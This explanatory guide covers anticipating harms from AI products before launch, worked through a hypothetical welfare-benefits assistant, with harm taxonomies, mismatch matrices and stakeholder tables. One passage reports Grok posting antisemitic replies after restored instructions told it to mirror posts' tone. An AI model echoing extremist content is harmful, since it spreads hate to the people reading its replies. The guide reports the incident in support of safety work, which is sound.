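# Finding how an AI product could cause harm before launch, and designing it to be inclusive and accessible

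## Harms, pathways to harm and the stages of product development

Anticipating harm from an AI product means working out, before launch, whom the product could hurt and through what chain of events, then changing the design to interrupt that chain. Companies and public bodies do this for chatbots, voice assistants and other generative products, which produce text, speech or images in response to a request. The methods come from professions that developed largely separately, including safety engineering, online content moderation and design for disabled people. Recorded incidents show why these methods are needed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive of harms and near misses involving algorithms, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, 279 of them added that year.

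### Harm, pathway and mitigation

A harm is a setback, dramatic or not, to a person's or group's health, money, rights, dignity or access to a service. Microsoft's *Types of harm*, a guide for software teams, gives the example of a job website that shuts out a homeless applicant by requiring a home address and phone number. Harms differ in how severe they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be reversed. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, separates actual from potential harm. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Before launch, a team can study only hazards, so the work depends heavily on reasoning about what those hazards could lead to.

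A pathway to harm is the chain of events that leads from a design choice, through the product's behaviour and a person's response, to a harm. Hoffmann, who studies AI incidents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a case from Arkansas. The state used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The algorithm worked from a health questionnaire and mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Officials acted on its results, and many people whose health had not changed lost much of their care. They complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. It had miscalculated for more than 19% of beneficiaries.

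Hoffmann starts the "chain of harm" at deployment. A product team has to start earlier, at the design choice, because that is the link it can still change. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes how an analyst can work either forward from something the system can do or backward from a harm.

A mitigation is a change that makes a harm less likely, less severe or easier to remedy. Two examples would be correcting the Arkansas formula and adding a complaints procedure in which a person rechecks the calculation. Hoffmann recommends such procedures because no testing catches every error.

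The Arkansas case also shows why a wrong output and a harm are separate events. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to release an AI system, writes the loss to expect from one kind of failure as three terms multiplied together:

expected loss per use = P(F) × P(H | F) × E(S | F, H)

F is the failure, H is the event that the failure causes harm despite the safeguards, and S is the size of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop's chatbot wrongly refuses a refund in 2 of every 1,000 conversations, that half of those customers give up, and that each of them loses £40. The expected loss is 0.002 × 0.5 × £40, or 4 pence a conversation. Over 100,000 conversations, 100 people lose £40 each. If a visible button for reaching a member of staff cuts the share who give up from a half to a tenth, the loss falls by four fifths, even though the chatbot makes as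 many mistakes as before.

The formula covers only harms with a numerical size, so Srivastava assesses damage such as lost reputation separately. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, which a team will miss if it looks only for errors. Hoffmann calls one form of this "integration harm", in which software does what its makers intended but is used in a setting where that hurts people. An audit of Amazon found that its search engine ranked products that misinform about vaccines above accurate ones, a side effect of ordinary ranking. The incident database probably underrepresents cases like this, because it relies on journalism and journalists prefer spectacular events.

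### Model and product

The model is the trained system that produces outputs. The product is the model plus its interface, instructions, filters, defaults, policies and support. Laws and technical papers usually say "system" where a designer would say "product". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found that definitions often blur the boundary between model and system. They propose that a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or of the architecture that uses those numbers.

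By that test, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the user's words, is outside the model. So is a database from which a chatbot looks up documents. Filters are harder to classify because some of them are themselves small trained models. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction in Recital 97, according to which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

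The chatbot Grok illustrated the difference in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that its developer, xAI, traced the behaviour to a few sentences of old instructions that an update had brought back. One line told the chatbot to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, which it also did with extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

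People disagree about how much of safety belongs to each layer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of models. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted much of their case but argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw the same distinction between "upstream" work, such as checking whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, and "downstream" work on a system in its context of use. The reply seems right, and it matters to anyone who buys a model from a supplier. The buyer can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon but usually cannot repair a gap in what the model learned, so it has to restrict the task, add a check or find another supplier.

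### Safety, inclusion and accessibility as separate aims

Trust and safety is the work online companies do to prevent, find and remedy abuse and harm on their services, from child sexual exploitation to misinformation. The Trust and Safety Professional Association's *Trust & Safety Curriculum* describes teams that set and enforce rules for behaviour on a service. The field developed on platforms where users publish to one another, but much of these teams' experience also applies to chatbots.

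Responsible AI is a neighbouring field that studies and addresses the effects of AI systems on people and society, including unfair treatment of particular groups. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) notes that its researchers have built databases of incidents and harm taxonomies, or organised lists of kinds of harm. The two fields have had less contact than their subjects would suggest. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* calls them "often-siloed" and says that debate about AI safety focuses on models and neglects the products people use.

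Safety by design means preventing harm through decisions made during development, rather than relying only on removing content or fixing faults afterwards. TSPA's *Safety by Design* compares it to a car's standard seatbelt. The association's three goals, in descending order of preference, are to prevent harm, reduce it and remedy it. On a messaging service, a default setting that stops strangers from contacting children prevents harm, a block button reduces it by cutting unwanted contact short, and an appeals process that restores an account after a wrongful ban remedies it. TSPA describes a range of practice, from informal efforts that depend on how well a safety team gets on with a product team to companies where safety is everyone's responsibility.

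Howell (2026) doubts that safety by design is workable. *Is safety by design ever feasible in an uncertain world* describes the version promoted by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which asks platforms to anticipate, detect and eliminate harms before they occur. That is a very demanding standard for a technology whose effects depend on who uses it and where. TSPA's *SbD* asks for less. It states that the goal is not to prevent all potential harms, and it includes remedy for those that still occur. Howell's doubt is therefore a much weaker objection to TSPA's version than to a promise to eliminate harms.

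Inclusive design means designing from the start with and for people whom a product made for an average user would exclude. *Designing for Inclusion*, from the web standards consortium W3C, lists age, income, education, location and language as well as ability. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *What is inclusive design?* distinguishes it from universal design, which began in architecture and industrial design. Unlike a doorway, which has one width for everybody, software can change its text size, pace or wording for each person, so its designers do not have to settle on a single version.

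Accessibility is narrower than inclusive design. It concerns whether disabled people can perceive, operate and understand a product, including with tools such as screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud. It covers people with visual, auditory, physical, speech, cognitive and neurological impairments, and has its own technical standards.

A product can meet one of these aims and miss another. A chatbot that works well with a screen reader may still tell a blind user to take a dangerous dose of medicine. A picture puzzle on a sign-in page makes a service safer for most users by blocking automated abuse, but it locks out people who cannot see the picture. eSafety (2025) lists safety as a means of digital inclusion, which is often true because abuse drives people off a service. TSPA likewise expects accessibility to usually strengthen safety, and warns only about conflicts with privacy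 and free speech. Safety and accessibility can still conflict, as they do in the picture puzzle, which is a reason to check each aim separately.

### A benefits assistant

For example, a public agency that pays welfare benefits might plan an assistant to answer questions about them. People could type or speak to it, and might ask which benefits exist, who qualifies, what documents to send, or how to appeal a refusal. The assistant would give information but not decide claims.

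The agency will buy access to a model from a commercial supplier rather than train one, and will build the rest of the product around it: the instructions, a store of official guidance for the model to use, the filters, the screens, the speech recognition and synthetic voice, and a route to a human adviser. In Hoffmann's terms, the supplier is the developer, the agency is the deployer and the people who ask questions are the users. Those users include disabled people, people writing in a second language and people in distress, some of whom have just lost an income. Relatives and charity workers will also ask questions on someone else's behalf.

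### What becomes expensive to change, and when

At the idea stage, the agency decides what the assistant is for, whom it should serve and whether it will add to the telephone service or replace part of it. These decisions are still on paper, so changing them takes only a few meetings. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values and Harms* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier studies of design practice to argue that designers have the most influence at this stage but the least structured help. Later, organisational momentum and technical commitments make large changes costly or unlikely. For example, the agency would find it hard to change the assistant's purpose once a minister has announced it and next year's budget includes the savings.

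At the design stage, the team decides whether people must log in, which questions the assistant answers and which it passes on, how it speaks, and when a human adviser takes over. These choices affect one another, so changing one late means changing others. If the team designs for the screen and adds voice afterwards, it has to rework answers that rely on tables and links, because neither makes much sense aloud. The team also needs to decide on human help early, because advisers need recruiting, training and a budget.

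During the build, some parts of the product are much easier to change than others. Instructions are text and take minutes to edit. Changing the model supplier is harder, because the contract may run for years and software written around one supplier's model takes work to move. Decisions about data can be harder still to undo, because the agency can later delete stored conversations but not copies that someone has already passed on.

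Before testing starts, the team chooses who will try the assistant, on what tasks, and what result is good enough for release, known as the release criterion. If the team recruits no screen-reader users, it must run the study again, because later analysis can't supply the missing data. Testing may also show that the original idea is at fault, and by then the launch date is probably public. Thomson Reuters' *human layer of AI building safety* therefore treats a safety process as credible only if it has the authority to delay a launch, halt a deployment or require a redesign.

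Decisions become harder to reverse after launch because people begin to rely on the assistant's answers. The agency can switch the assistant off immediately, but it cannot as easily reopen a telephone line whose staff have left or make up for the months that someone lost after a wrong answer. Launching to a small group first, with the old service still running, leaves more of these decisions reversible.

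The product keeps changing after launch. The supplier updates the model, parliament changes the benefit rules, and new groups of people arrive. eSafety (2024) counts constant monitoring for unanticipated harms as part of safety by design, and Thomson Reuters advises setting automatic triggers for a fresh review, such as a product update or a pattern in user reports. Retesting everything after every change would be slow. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of test evidence with the exact configuration it applies to, an expiry date and the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. The proposal has not yet been tested empirically. In the agency's case, if the supplier replaced the model, the tests of the assistant's answers would lapse, but the check that the telephone number on the screen reaches a human adviser would remain valid.

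## Deciding whether an AI idea should be built at all

Before a team works out how to make an AI product safe, it can ask whether the idea could ever work well enough to justify building it. Many organisations seem to skip this step. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of AI controversies and found that 85% had ended only after deployment. The database exaggerates the pattern, since projects dropped before launch rarely make the news. But most of the 28 practitioners they surveyed also reported no specific process for deciding whether to build. One described a chatbot for public assistance applications that the organisation abandoned only at deployment.

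Practitioners in the survey also described 17 projects that their organisations had dropped or, in their view, should have dropped. Development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14 of them, and ethical concerns in only 3. A team worried about harm may therefore have a better chance of stopping a project by showing that the idea won't work than by arguing that it's harmful.

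### Needed and expected performance

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for making that argument early. An AI mismatch is a gap between how well a system must perform a task to help people without harming them and how well a team can realistically expect it to perform. The paper's example is speech transcription. Moderate performance is enough for voicemail because the reader can still work out who rang and why when some words are wrong. A court transcript with as many mistakes is inadequate because the precise wording matters.

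Performance here means how well the system does a job that somebody needs done, which a technical score may not capture. A model can predict accurately and still be useless to social workers if its predictions aren't relevant to their decisions.

The researchers built the method from 774 cases of AI in use. They collected 478 incidents of harm and merged similar ones, which left 261. They then added about 64 widely used applications, such as Siri, and 449 industry case studies. The ordinary products matter because a collection of failures alone can't show what distinguishes failures from successes. Over a year of weekly discussions, the team reduced the causes of harm to seven factors and drew each as a three-by-three matrix.

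| Matrix | What a team compares |
|---|---|
| Required Performance | The performance the task needs and the performance the team expects |
| Disparate Performance | How unevenly the system is likely to serve different groups and how much that matters for the task |
| Cost of Errors | The performance the team expects and how serious the consequences of an error would be |
| Data Quality | How good the available data is and how much poor data the task can tolerate |
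| Model Unobservables | How important the facts missing from the data are and how far their absence would affect performance |
| Expectation of Errors | How often users expect mistakes and how many they can tolerate |
| Error Detection & Mitigation | How easily people can notice an error and how much work it takes to correct |

A team judges an idea mainly on Required Performance, Disparate Performance and Cost of Errors. The other four help the team decide where the idea belongs on those grids.

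The Required Performance matrix plots expected performance on the horizontal axis and required performance on the vertical axis, with rising risk marked in yellow, pink and red. Suppose a team expects moderate performance from its transcription software. Voicemail requires no more than that, so it falls in the uncoloured, low-risk part of the grid. Court transcription sits higher up because it requires better performance than the software can provide. The team can look for better software or a different task.

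Saxena and colleagues tried the matrices on three pairs of real systems. One pair comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's Family Screening Tool scores calls to a child welfare hotline by the likelihood that the child will enter foster care within two years. Scores above a threshold trigger an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them. An error can break up a family or leave a child in danger, so the tool needs excellent performance, which the county's patchy records are unlikely to support.

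The county's other tool, Hello Baby, makes a similar prediction from similar records, but the county uses it to offer parents of newborns help that they can decline. If the prediction is wrong, a family either gets an offer it doesn't need or receives only the basic services open to everyone. Hello Baby can work with moderate performance because the county takes less drastic action based on its predictions.

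Thomson Reuters sold banks fraud detection software that could freeze a suspicious payment until a person reviewed it. The company then bought Fraud Detect, which uses weaker data, including social media and credit reports, to assess applications for public benefits, and can deny or suspend benefits automatically. According to Saxena and colleagues, it left about 600,000 people in California without benefits despite legitimate claims.

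### Comparing ideas before choosing one

Largely the same researchers tested a quicker routine with working professionals. In *Making the Right Thing*, 15 designers, data scientists, product managers and others formed four teams and judged six ideas for a fictional education company. A "concept card" for each idea listed what the system would do, what data it needed, and who would pay for it, use it, deliver it and be affected by it. Participants first answered 15 questions alone, rating each point high, medium or low. Questions about harm were mixed in with questions about whether people would want the product and whether the company could build and afford it. Each team then placed the ideas on a grid of risk against benefit.

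All four teams rated a system for grading teachers and a system for watching students' faces during exams as high risk and low benefit, the worst combination. They agreed quickly about risks but argued longer about benefits, because participants kept asking who would receive them. The teacher-grading system would help school administrators, but the risk would fall on teachers, who would neither buy nor use it. Participants also rewrote ideas without being asked. One suggested that an essay-marking system could instead give teachers example essays for comparison and leave the marking to them.

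The agreement between teams is encouraging but doesn't prove they were right. The researchers had drawn the riskier ideas from known incidents, and no participant's career depended on any of the ideas. Most participants also had no say over new products in their own jobs. Those who did described board members and investors overruling them in favour of ambitious, risky projects.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues offer a toolkit for an earlier stage, when designers are still coming up with the idea. It has a library of eight AI capabilities, such as forecasting and detecting, and 24 cards that connect a value, such as autonomy, to possible harms. Designers also place their ideas on a map with one value on each axis. One designer had planned a personalised news feed for every resident of a neighbourhood. Using the map led the designer to ask whether people who each see a different neighbourhood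 are really living together, and to add a feed that everyone would share.

Twelve designers used the toolkit in sessions of about 90 minutes. Those who reached the harm cards in the first ten minutes averaged 3.26 major revisions to their ideas, compared with 1.84 for those who reached them later. This is weak evidence that seeing harms early causes more rethinking. The group was tiny, and the designers could use the toolkit's parts in any order, so the more reflective ones may have picked up the cards sooner.

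In an earlier survey, 30 designers who had watched videos of the toolkit rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 but their likelihood of adopting it at only 5.57. Many disliked having to leave their usual design software, so the researchers moved the toolkit into it. They also removed a seven-point slider for scoring values, after designers objected that the numbers were arbitrary. The agency in the running example would do better to keep its ratings rough too, because nobody knows enough about a product that doesn't exist yet to score it precisely.

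### Three versions of the benefits assistant

"An assistant that answers questions about benefits" is too vague to place on a grid. It could mean a tool that directs people to the right official page, one that explains a rule in plain words, or one that tells people whether they qualify. The same model could power all three, but they need very different levels of performance.

The page finder needs only moderate performance, because someone who asks about childcare and gets a page about housing will usually notice and try again. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) tested seven models on a harder version of this task, finding the services that matched a person's needs, location, schedule and documents among 3,971 in Indiana. Across 240 conversations with simulated users, the best model chose correctly 67.5% of the time. Its score fell from 82.5% to 52.5% when nothing matched the person's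 first request and it had to ask where they could be flexible. When users contradicted themselves, no model scored above 50%.

The page finder should do better than that, since it doesn't have to match opening hours or paperwork, and it can offer several pages at once. Leaving out a relevant page would still be a serious error, because a person who has never heard of a benefit can't notice that its page is missing.

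The rule explainer needs to be much more reliable, because a wrong explanation can look just like a right one and carries the agency's name. Someone who hears the wrong deadline may lose the chance to appeal. As a rough comparison from another field, *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tested models on British public health guidance and found that GPT-4.5's accuracy on material for the general public was between 94.7% and 97.1%. Newer models may do better, but even if only 2% of explanations were wrong, an assistant answering 50,000 questions a month would give 1,000 wrong explanations. Showing the official passage beside each explanation would help people catch some of them, which improves the idea's position on the Error Detection & Mitigation matrix without a better model.

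The eligibility checker has to collect the right facts and then apply the rules to them. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) presents a test of both steps together. In one simplified example, a training scheme accepts unemployed people who also meet one of several other conditions, such as being homeless, having been in foster care or receiving food assistance. An assistant that doesn't ask about foster care could turn away someone who qualifies.

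Exceptions make the task harder. Imagine a rule that disqualifies anyone with savings above £10,000, unless the money is compensation for an injury, which counts only after a year. A model that applies only the first clause will wrongly reject someone who received compensation last month. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports errors of this kind. In March 2026, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of invented rules for certifying spacecraft, and it answered 61 of 68 cases correctly. They reran the seven failed cases ten times each, and it got all 70 attempts wrong. Every mistake rejected an applicant who qualified. More detailed instructions cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful acceptances. Simpson and colleagues sell a competing product, though they have published their test cases so others can check the results.

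For the agency, a wrongful "no" is the worst outcome. The person may never apply, so there is no claim for staff to review and no decision to appeal. The error is severe and almost invisible, so the task needs excellent performance. The Disparate Performance matrix adds the concern that a model's answer may vary with how a person talks. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) examines this problem using questions about 50 government benefits, among other subjects.

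The agency could follow Allegheny County's example and give the model an easier task. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for behavioural health organisations in which GPT-4 only extracts facts such as age, income and savings. Human-written formulas based on official rules then assess whether the person is likely to qualify. The model can still extract a fact incorrectly, but the agency could ask the person to check and correct the facts before running the formulas.

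The agency could also give the assistant to its advisers instead of the public. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Because the benefit depended on accuracy, it would be risky to rely on advisers to catch every mistake.

On this evidence, the agency could reasonably start with the page finder and test a rule explainer that quotes its sources, but should leave eligibility to formulas or human advisers for now.

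### Why the judgement needs a date

The mismatch approach has had only a preliminary evaluation. Saxena and colleagues themselves placed the six systems on the matrices, mostly with hindsight. A fraud detector's need for better data is easy to see afterwards, but the people who commissioned it might have expected it to perform well and placed it in a safe part of the matrix. A team can reduce this risk by asking someone with no stake in the project to estimate performance, and by demanding test results where they exist. The approach also leaves out deliberate misuse, which needs a separate check.

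Estimates of what a model can do also go out of date quickly. One of the six systems was a bot that wrote articles for the website Gizmodo and muddled the order of the Star Wars films. Saxena and colleagues wrote that getting such things right took a common-sense understanding of time that was "beyond LLM capabilities". As of late 2026, that claim is no longer a sound reason to reject an idea.

A model's performance can change even when its name doesn't. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their spacecraft test in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although no new version had been announced. A later change might make performance worse. The agency should therefore give each of these early judgements an expiry date, as Srivastava proposes for test evidence.

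Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations also write down what would justify reviving an abandoned idea. For the eligibility checker, the agency might require no wrongful rejections in 1,000 varied cases written by its own benefits staff. Even with no errors in 1,000 independent cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%.

A better model improves only expected performance. A wrongful "no" would harm a claimant just as much as before, and people who had learned to trust the assistant might be less likely to question its answers.

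## Listing who could be harmed and in what ways

Suppose the agency settles on a page finder and a rule explainer that quotes official guidance. One way for its team to work out whom these tools could hurt is to draw a table with people in the rows and kinds of harm in the columns, then ask for each cell how that person could suffer that harm. A team that only brainstorms can easily spend the whole session on wrong answers given to the user, which is just one cell of the table.

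### The people in the rows

Users are the people who type or speak to the assistant, whether for themselves or for someone else.

The people an output is about may never use the product. If a man asks whether his mother's savings affect her claim and gets a wrong answer, she is the one who loses money. The agency may also store details of her finances that she never chose to share.

Bystanders are people who neither use the assistant nor appear in its answers. They include a child in a household that misses a payment, a neighbour whose voice the microphone picks up, and people who still phone the agency and wait longer because it has moved advisers off the phones.

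Workers who could be harmed include the agency's advisers, who take over when the assistant has confused or upset someone, and the people the supplier pays to label data or review disturbing material. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which Krystal Kauffman of the Distributed AI Research Institute described how surveillance discouraged content moderators in Kenya from taking breaks, even when they needed to get away from harmful content. Tom Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described call centre training that used only older white men as examples of good practice, so everyone else had to copy them. The agency could repeat that mistake by scoring its advisers on how closely they match the assistant's wording.

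### Who gets hurt in recorded incidents

Incident records suggest that people other than users deserve much of the team's attention. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth (2025) analyzed 499 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar archive. For each incident, they recorded what failed, what harm followed and who suffered it. In one, a Colorado lawyer filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They recorded two failures, that ChatGPT invented the cases and that the lawyer used it improperly, and listed both the lawyer and the client as harmed.

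Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. The largest category was harm to autonomy, with 178 incidents, mostly impersonation or identity theft (108) and loss of rights over one's own work or likeness (69). Political and economic harm came next with 106, nearly all of it political manipulation. Nine incidents involved physical harm.

In total, 301 incidents involved a failure in how someone used the system, and 198 of those involved malicious use. Faults in development and testing contributed to 118 incidents, including 56 in which the system presented false claims as fact. Design failures, mainly in how developers collected data, contributed to 112, and release failures contributed to nine. Some incidents had more than one kind of failure. Failures in use tended to harm people who weren't using the system, while development faults tended to harm users. A team that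 checks only whether the system's answers are accurate is therefore mainly protecting users.

The agency shouldn't copy these proportions into its own table. Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, which a benefits assistant wouldn't need to produce, and sudden events that attract attention are overrepresented in the archives. Where the outcome was unclear, the researchers assumed the worst. They recorded a loss of benefits or entitlements in only one of the 499 incidents, although a wrongful "no" is the agency's worst outcome.

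### Why children need a row

Children belong in the table even if the agency restricts the assistant to adults. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Katia Potapov of the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual exploitation, explains why such a rule isn't enough. Children can get past it by using a shared device, borrowing an account or passing a weak age check. An age check also doesn't stop adults from using the product to harm children who never use it, for example by having it write messages for grooming a child on another service.

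Potapov gives no figures for how often either happens, and the Coalition wants worried companies to join. But the argument depends only on the fact that an access rule doesn't control what anyone does after getting in.

The benefits assistant is more likely to harm children in more ordinary ways. For example, a 12-year-old whose parents speak little English might ask the questions for them, and a mistake would then harm the whole family. An adults-only rule could make this worse, because the child would claim to be 18 and the assistant would answer as if an adult were reading.

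### Archetypes of an abuser and a survivor

Design teams often work with personas, which are detailed portraits of typical users, usually based on interviews and surveys. Personas are a poor way to find abuse because a team is unlikely to find abusers willing to be interviewed. The Process for Inclusive Safety, a method described in the web design magazine A List Apart, uses archetypes instead. The team bases each archetype on research into how people have misused similar products, and describes the person's goal rather than their age, job and habits.

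The abuser archetype wants to use the product to harm someone. The survivor archetype wants to prevent the abuse, find out that it's happening, stop it or regain control. A team may need several survivor archetypes, because survivors differ in how much they know about the abuse. Someone who doesn't realise that her former partner is tracking her needs an alert. If she knows he keeps finding her but can't tell how, she needs an explanation, and if he has changed her password, she needs a way back into her account.

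For the benefits assistant, one abuser might be a man who controls his partner's money and suspects that she plans to leave. He looks through the saved conversations on their shared tablet for questions about single-parent benefits. The corresponding survivor is his partner, who wants to ask those questions without leaving a record. Another abuser might copy the assistant's name and voice to collect claimants' bank details.

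Once the team has its archetypes, it tries to think of abuses it didn't find in its research. An article in *A List Apart* suggests spending half an hour on the wildest possibilities, in the style of the television series *Black Mirror*, before moving to realistic ones. Teams can stop once they have spent at least four hours and run out of ideas. The method comes from the author's design practice. It makes someone argue from the abuser's side, but the article reports no trial of whether teams that use archetypes find more harms.

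### Choosing the columns

A team can borrow its columns from an existing harm taxonomy, but taxonomies from different fields lead it to notice different harms. For example, a woman who has left a violent partner might speak to the assistant in her second language. The speech recognition gets her words wrong, the assistant explains the wrong payment, and she never applies for emergency money she could have received. The assistant also saves the conversation to her account. Her former partner, who still knows the password, reads it and learns which town she has moved to.

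Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and grouped the harms in them under five headings:

- Allocative harm is an unfair distribution of money, opportunities or other resources.
- Representational harm comes from portraying some groups as lesser than others.
- Quality-of-service harm comes from a product that works worse for some people because of who they are or how they speak or write.
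- Interpersonal harm affects relations between people, as when someone uses technology to stalk or threaten another person.
- Societal harm affects whole communities or institutions, for instance by entrenching inequality.

In the woman's case, the mishearing is a quality-of-service harm, the missed payment is allocative, and the former partner's discovery is interpersonal. Such overlap is normal; Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of their sources. However, none of the five headings would prompt a team to ask how she could get the mistake corrected.

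The headings also partly reflect how the researchers searched. They looked for papers containing "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so both were almost certain to appear among the headings. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that any classification draws attention to some problems and away from others.

Microsoft's guide has nearly 40 narrower types of harm, each with an example and most with questions for the team. One is discrimination in insurance and benefits. Another, interference with private life, covers the saved conversation. A third, "loss of effective remedy", includes a question about how people could contest a decision. Answering it would remind the team that the woman has no decision to appeal. The guide covers the mishearing less well. The closest types concern people who lack skills, equipment or a good connection, and products that developers tested on too few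 kinds of user.

The Trust & Safety Professional Association's resource library has headings for harassment, privacy, identity, child exploitation, and violence and criminal behaviour. A team using them would immediately identify the risk from the former partner. It could easily miss the harm from the wrong explanation, because no one in that conversation was abusing anyone. The closest heading is "Misinformation", but on a platform that usually means false claims users spread to one another.

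The association's more formal list, *Abuse Types*, dates from June 2021, before chatbots like this one were in wide use. François and Olaizola Rosenblat make it core reading for students in *Introduction to Trust & Safety*. *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards* (Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses the association's categories to analyse the community guidelines of 12 platforms. Such guidelines govern what users may do, and the categories are most useful for that purpose.

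The agency could use Shelby and colleagues' five headings as its columns, since that is a manageable number, and add a sixth column for remedy. It could then use Microsoft's questions and the association's topics as prompts while filling in the cells.

### A first table for the benefits assistant

This extract from the agency's draft leaves out the columns for representational and societal harm. Each cell has one example, but a full table would have several.

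| Who | Loses money or a service | Gets worse service than others | Someone uses the product against them | Can't get a mistake put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant using the assistant | Misses an appeal deadline after a wrong explanation | Repeats every question because the software mishears her accent | Her partner reads a saved conversation and learns that she plans to leave | Has no proof of what the assistant told her |
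| Mother whose son asks for her | Loses part of her benefit because he got the wrong savings rule | Nothing listed yet | He uses what he learns to claim in her name | Never finds out that he asked |
| Child in a claimant's household | Goes without free school meals because no one heard of them | Interprets for a parent whom the assistant can't understand | A violent parent finds the family's new town | Depends on an adult to complain |
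| Agency adviser | Loses work when the agency cuts the telephone service | Has to start again with callers whose language the assistant summarises badly | A manager uses the conversation records to monitor every call | Takes the blame for an answer the assistant gave |

Microsoft suggests rating each harm by its severity, how many people it could affect, how likely it is and how often it would occur. The agency shouldn't estimate likelihood from complaints alone, since people don't complain about missing out on benefits they never heard of.

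The empty cell shows only that the team thought of nothing to put there. A charity worker who helps older claimants might quickly think of something.

### Asking the people in the rows

*Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, describes five purposes for involving the public: learning whether people need the product, collecting or labelling data, looking for risks and failures, testing how people use the product, and having outsiders oversee it after launch. The purpose affects whom to invite. Ordinary user research usually concentrates on the largest group of users, but to find harms, Partnership on AI advises recruiting people at greater risk of direct harm, people who don't use the product but are affected by it, and open critics of the organisation or of AI. Disabled claimants will also need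 separate trials.

User research often starts when the design is largely finished, which may be too late for these people to change it substantially. At the National Academies workshop, Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan argued for sharing decisions with a community from the outset, and said that early involvement makes a team much more likely to anticipate harms. Claimants who join at the idea stage, when the agency can still easily change its plans, might ask it to have a person ring them back rather than build a chatbot.

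Partnership on AI recommends paying participants, asking what form of compensation they want, and covering costs such as travel, meals and childcare. A List Apart advises offering survivors of abuse payment in the first message. It also suggests interviewing advocates before survivors, so that the team knows enough to avoid causing fresh distress. Before inviting anyone, the agency should find out whether a fee could count as income and reduce a claimant's benefit.

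The team also has to decide what participants can change, and tell them before they start. Partnership on AI recommends letting product teams return to an earlier stage of development when participants find a problem there. Some problems will be in the supplier's model, which the agency can't change, so Partnership on AI suggests that organisations building on the same model approach its developer together.

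Evidence that affected people identify harms that experts miss is thinner than the advice implies. Dillahunt's claim is a researcher's judgement from experience. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic offered the workshop a partial comparison, which covered rules for a model rather than lists of harms. Ganguli's team had written principles for how its AI models should behave, then invited members of the public to suggest and debate rules using an online tool called Polis. The public's principles appeared to produce a less biased model, although the team's own had also seemed to work well, and Ganguli said outside validation would be valuable.

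The agency could run a more direct test at little cost. Its staff would fill in the table first, claimants and advisers would fill in a blank copy separately, and the team would count the harms that appeared in only one version. The count would show whether the meetings had added anything, though not which harms were real.

### Objections to consultation

Critics call it "participant washing" when an organisation holds workshops and advertises them but changes nothing. An organisation may even have a reason to avoid learning too much, because, as Partnership on AI points out, a company loses "plausible deniability" at launch once consultation has exposed a serious problem. The organisation could publish each suggestion with its decision and the reason for it. That wouldn't force it to listen, but outsiders could see whether it had. It shouldn't consult people if every important choice is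 already fixed.

Consultation can also wear out the people it is supposed to protect. Gloria Washington of Howard University told the workshop that communities often enter the conversation only after something has hurt them, and too often give up their own time and money to take part. Payment makes up for some of this, but it doesn't make painful events easier to retell. Partnership on AI lists recruiting the same participants repeatedly as a common problem. It advises teams to read existing research first, especially work by members of the community, and to build links with many groups instead of relying on a few. Reading first means the agency needn't ask a survivor to describe something a charity has already documented.

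A dozen claimants who are free one afternoon can't speak for everyone on benefits, and Partnership on AI itself warns against generalising from individuals to whole populations. How much this matters depends on how the agency uses their answers. One credible account, such as a woman explaining how her partner read her messages, is enough to add a harm to the table, but the team needs surveys or usage data to estimate how common the problem is.

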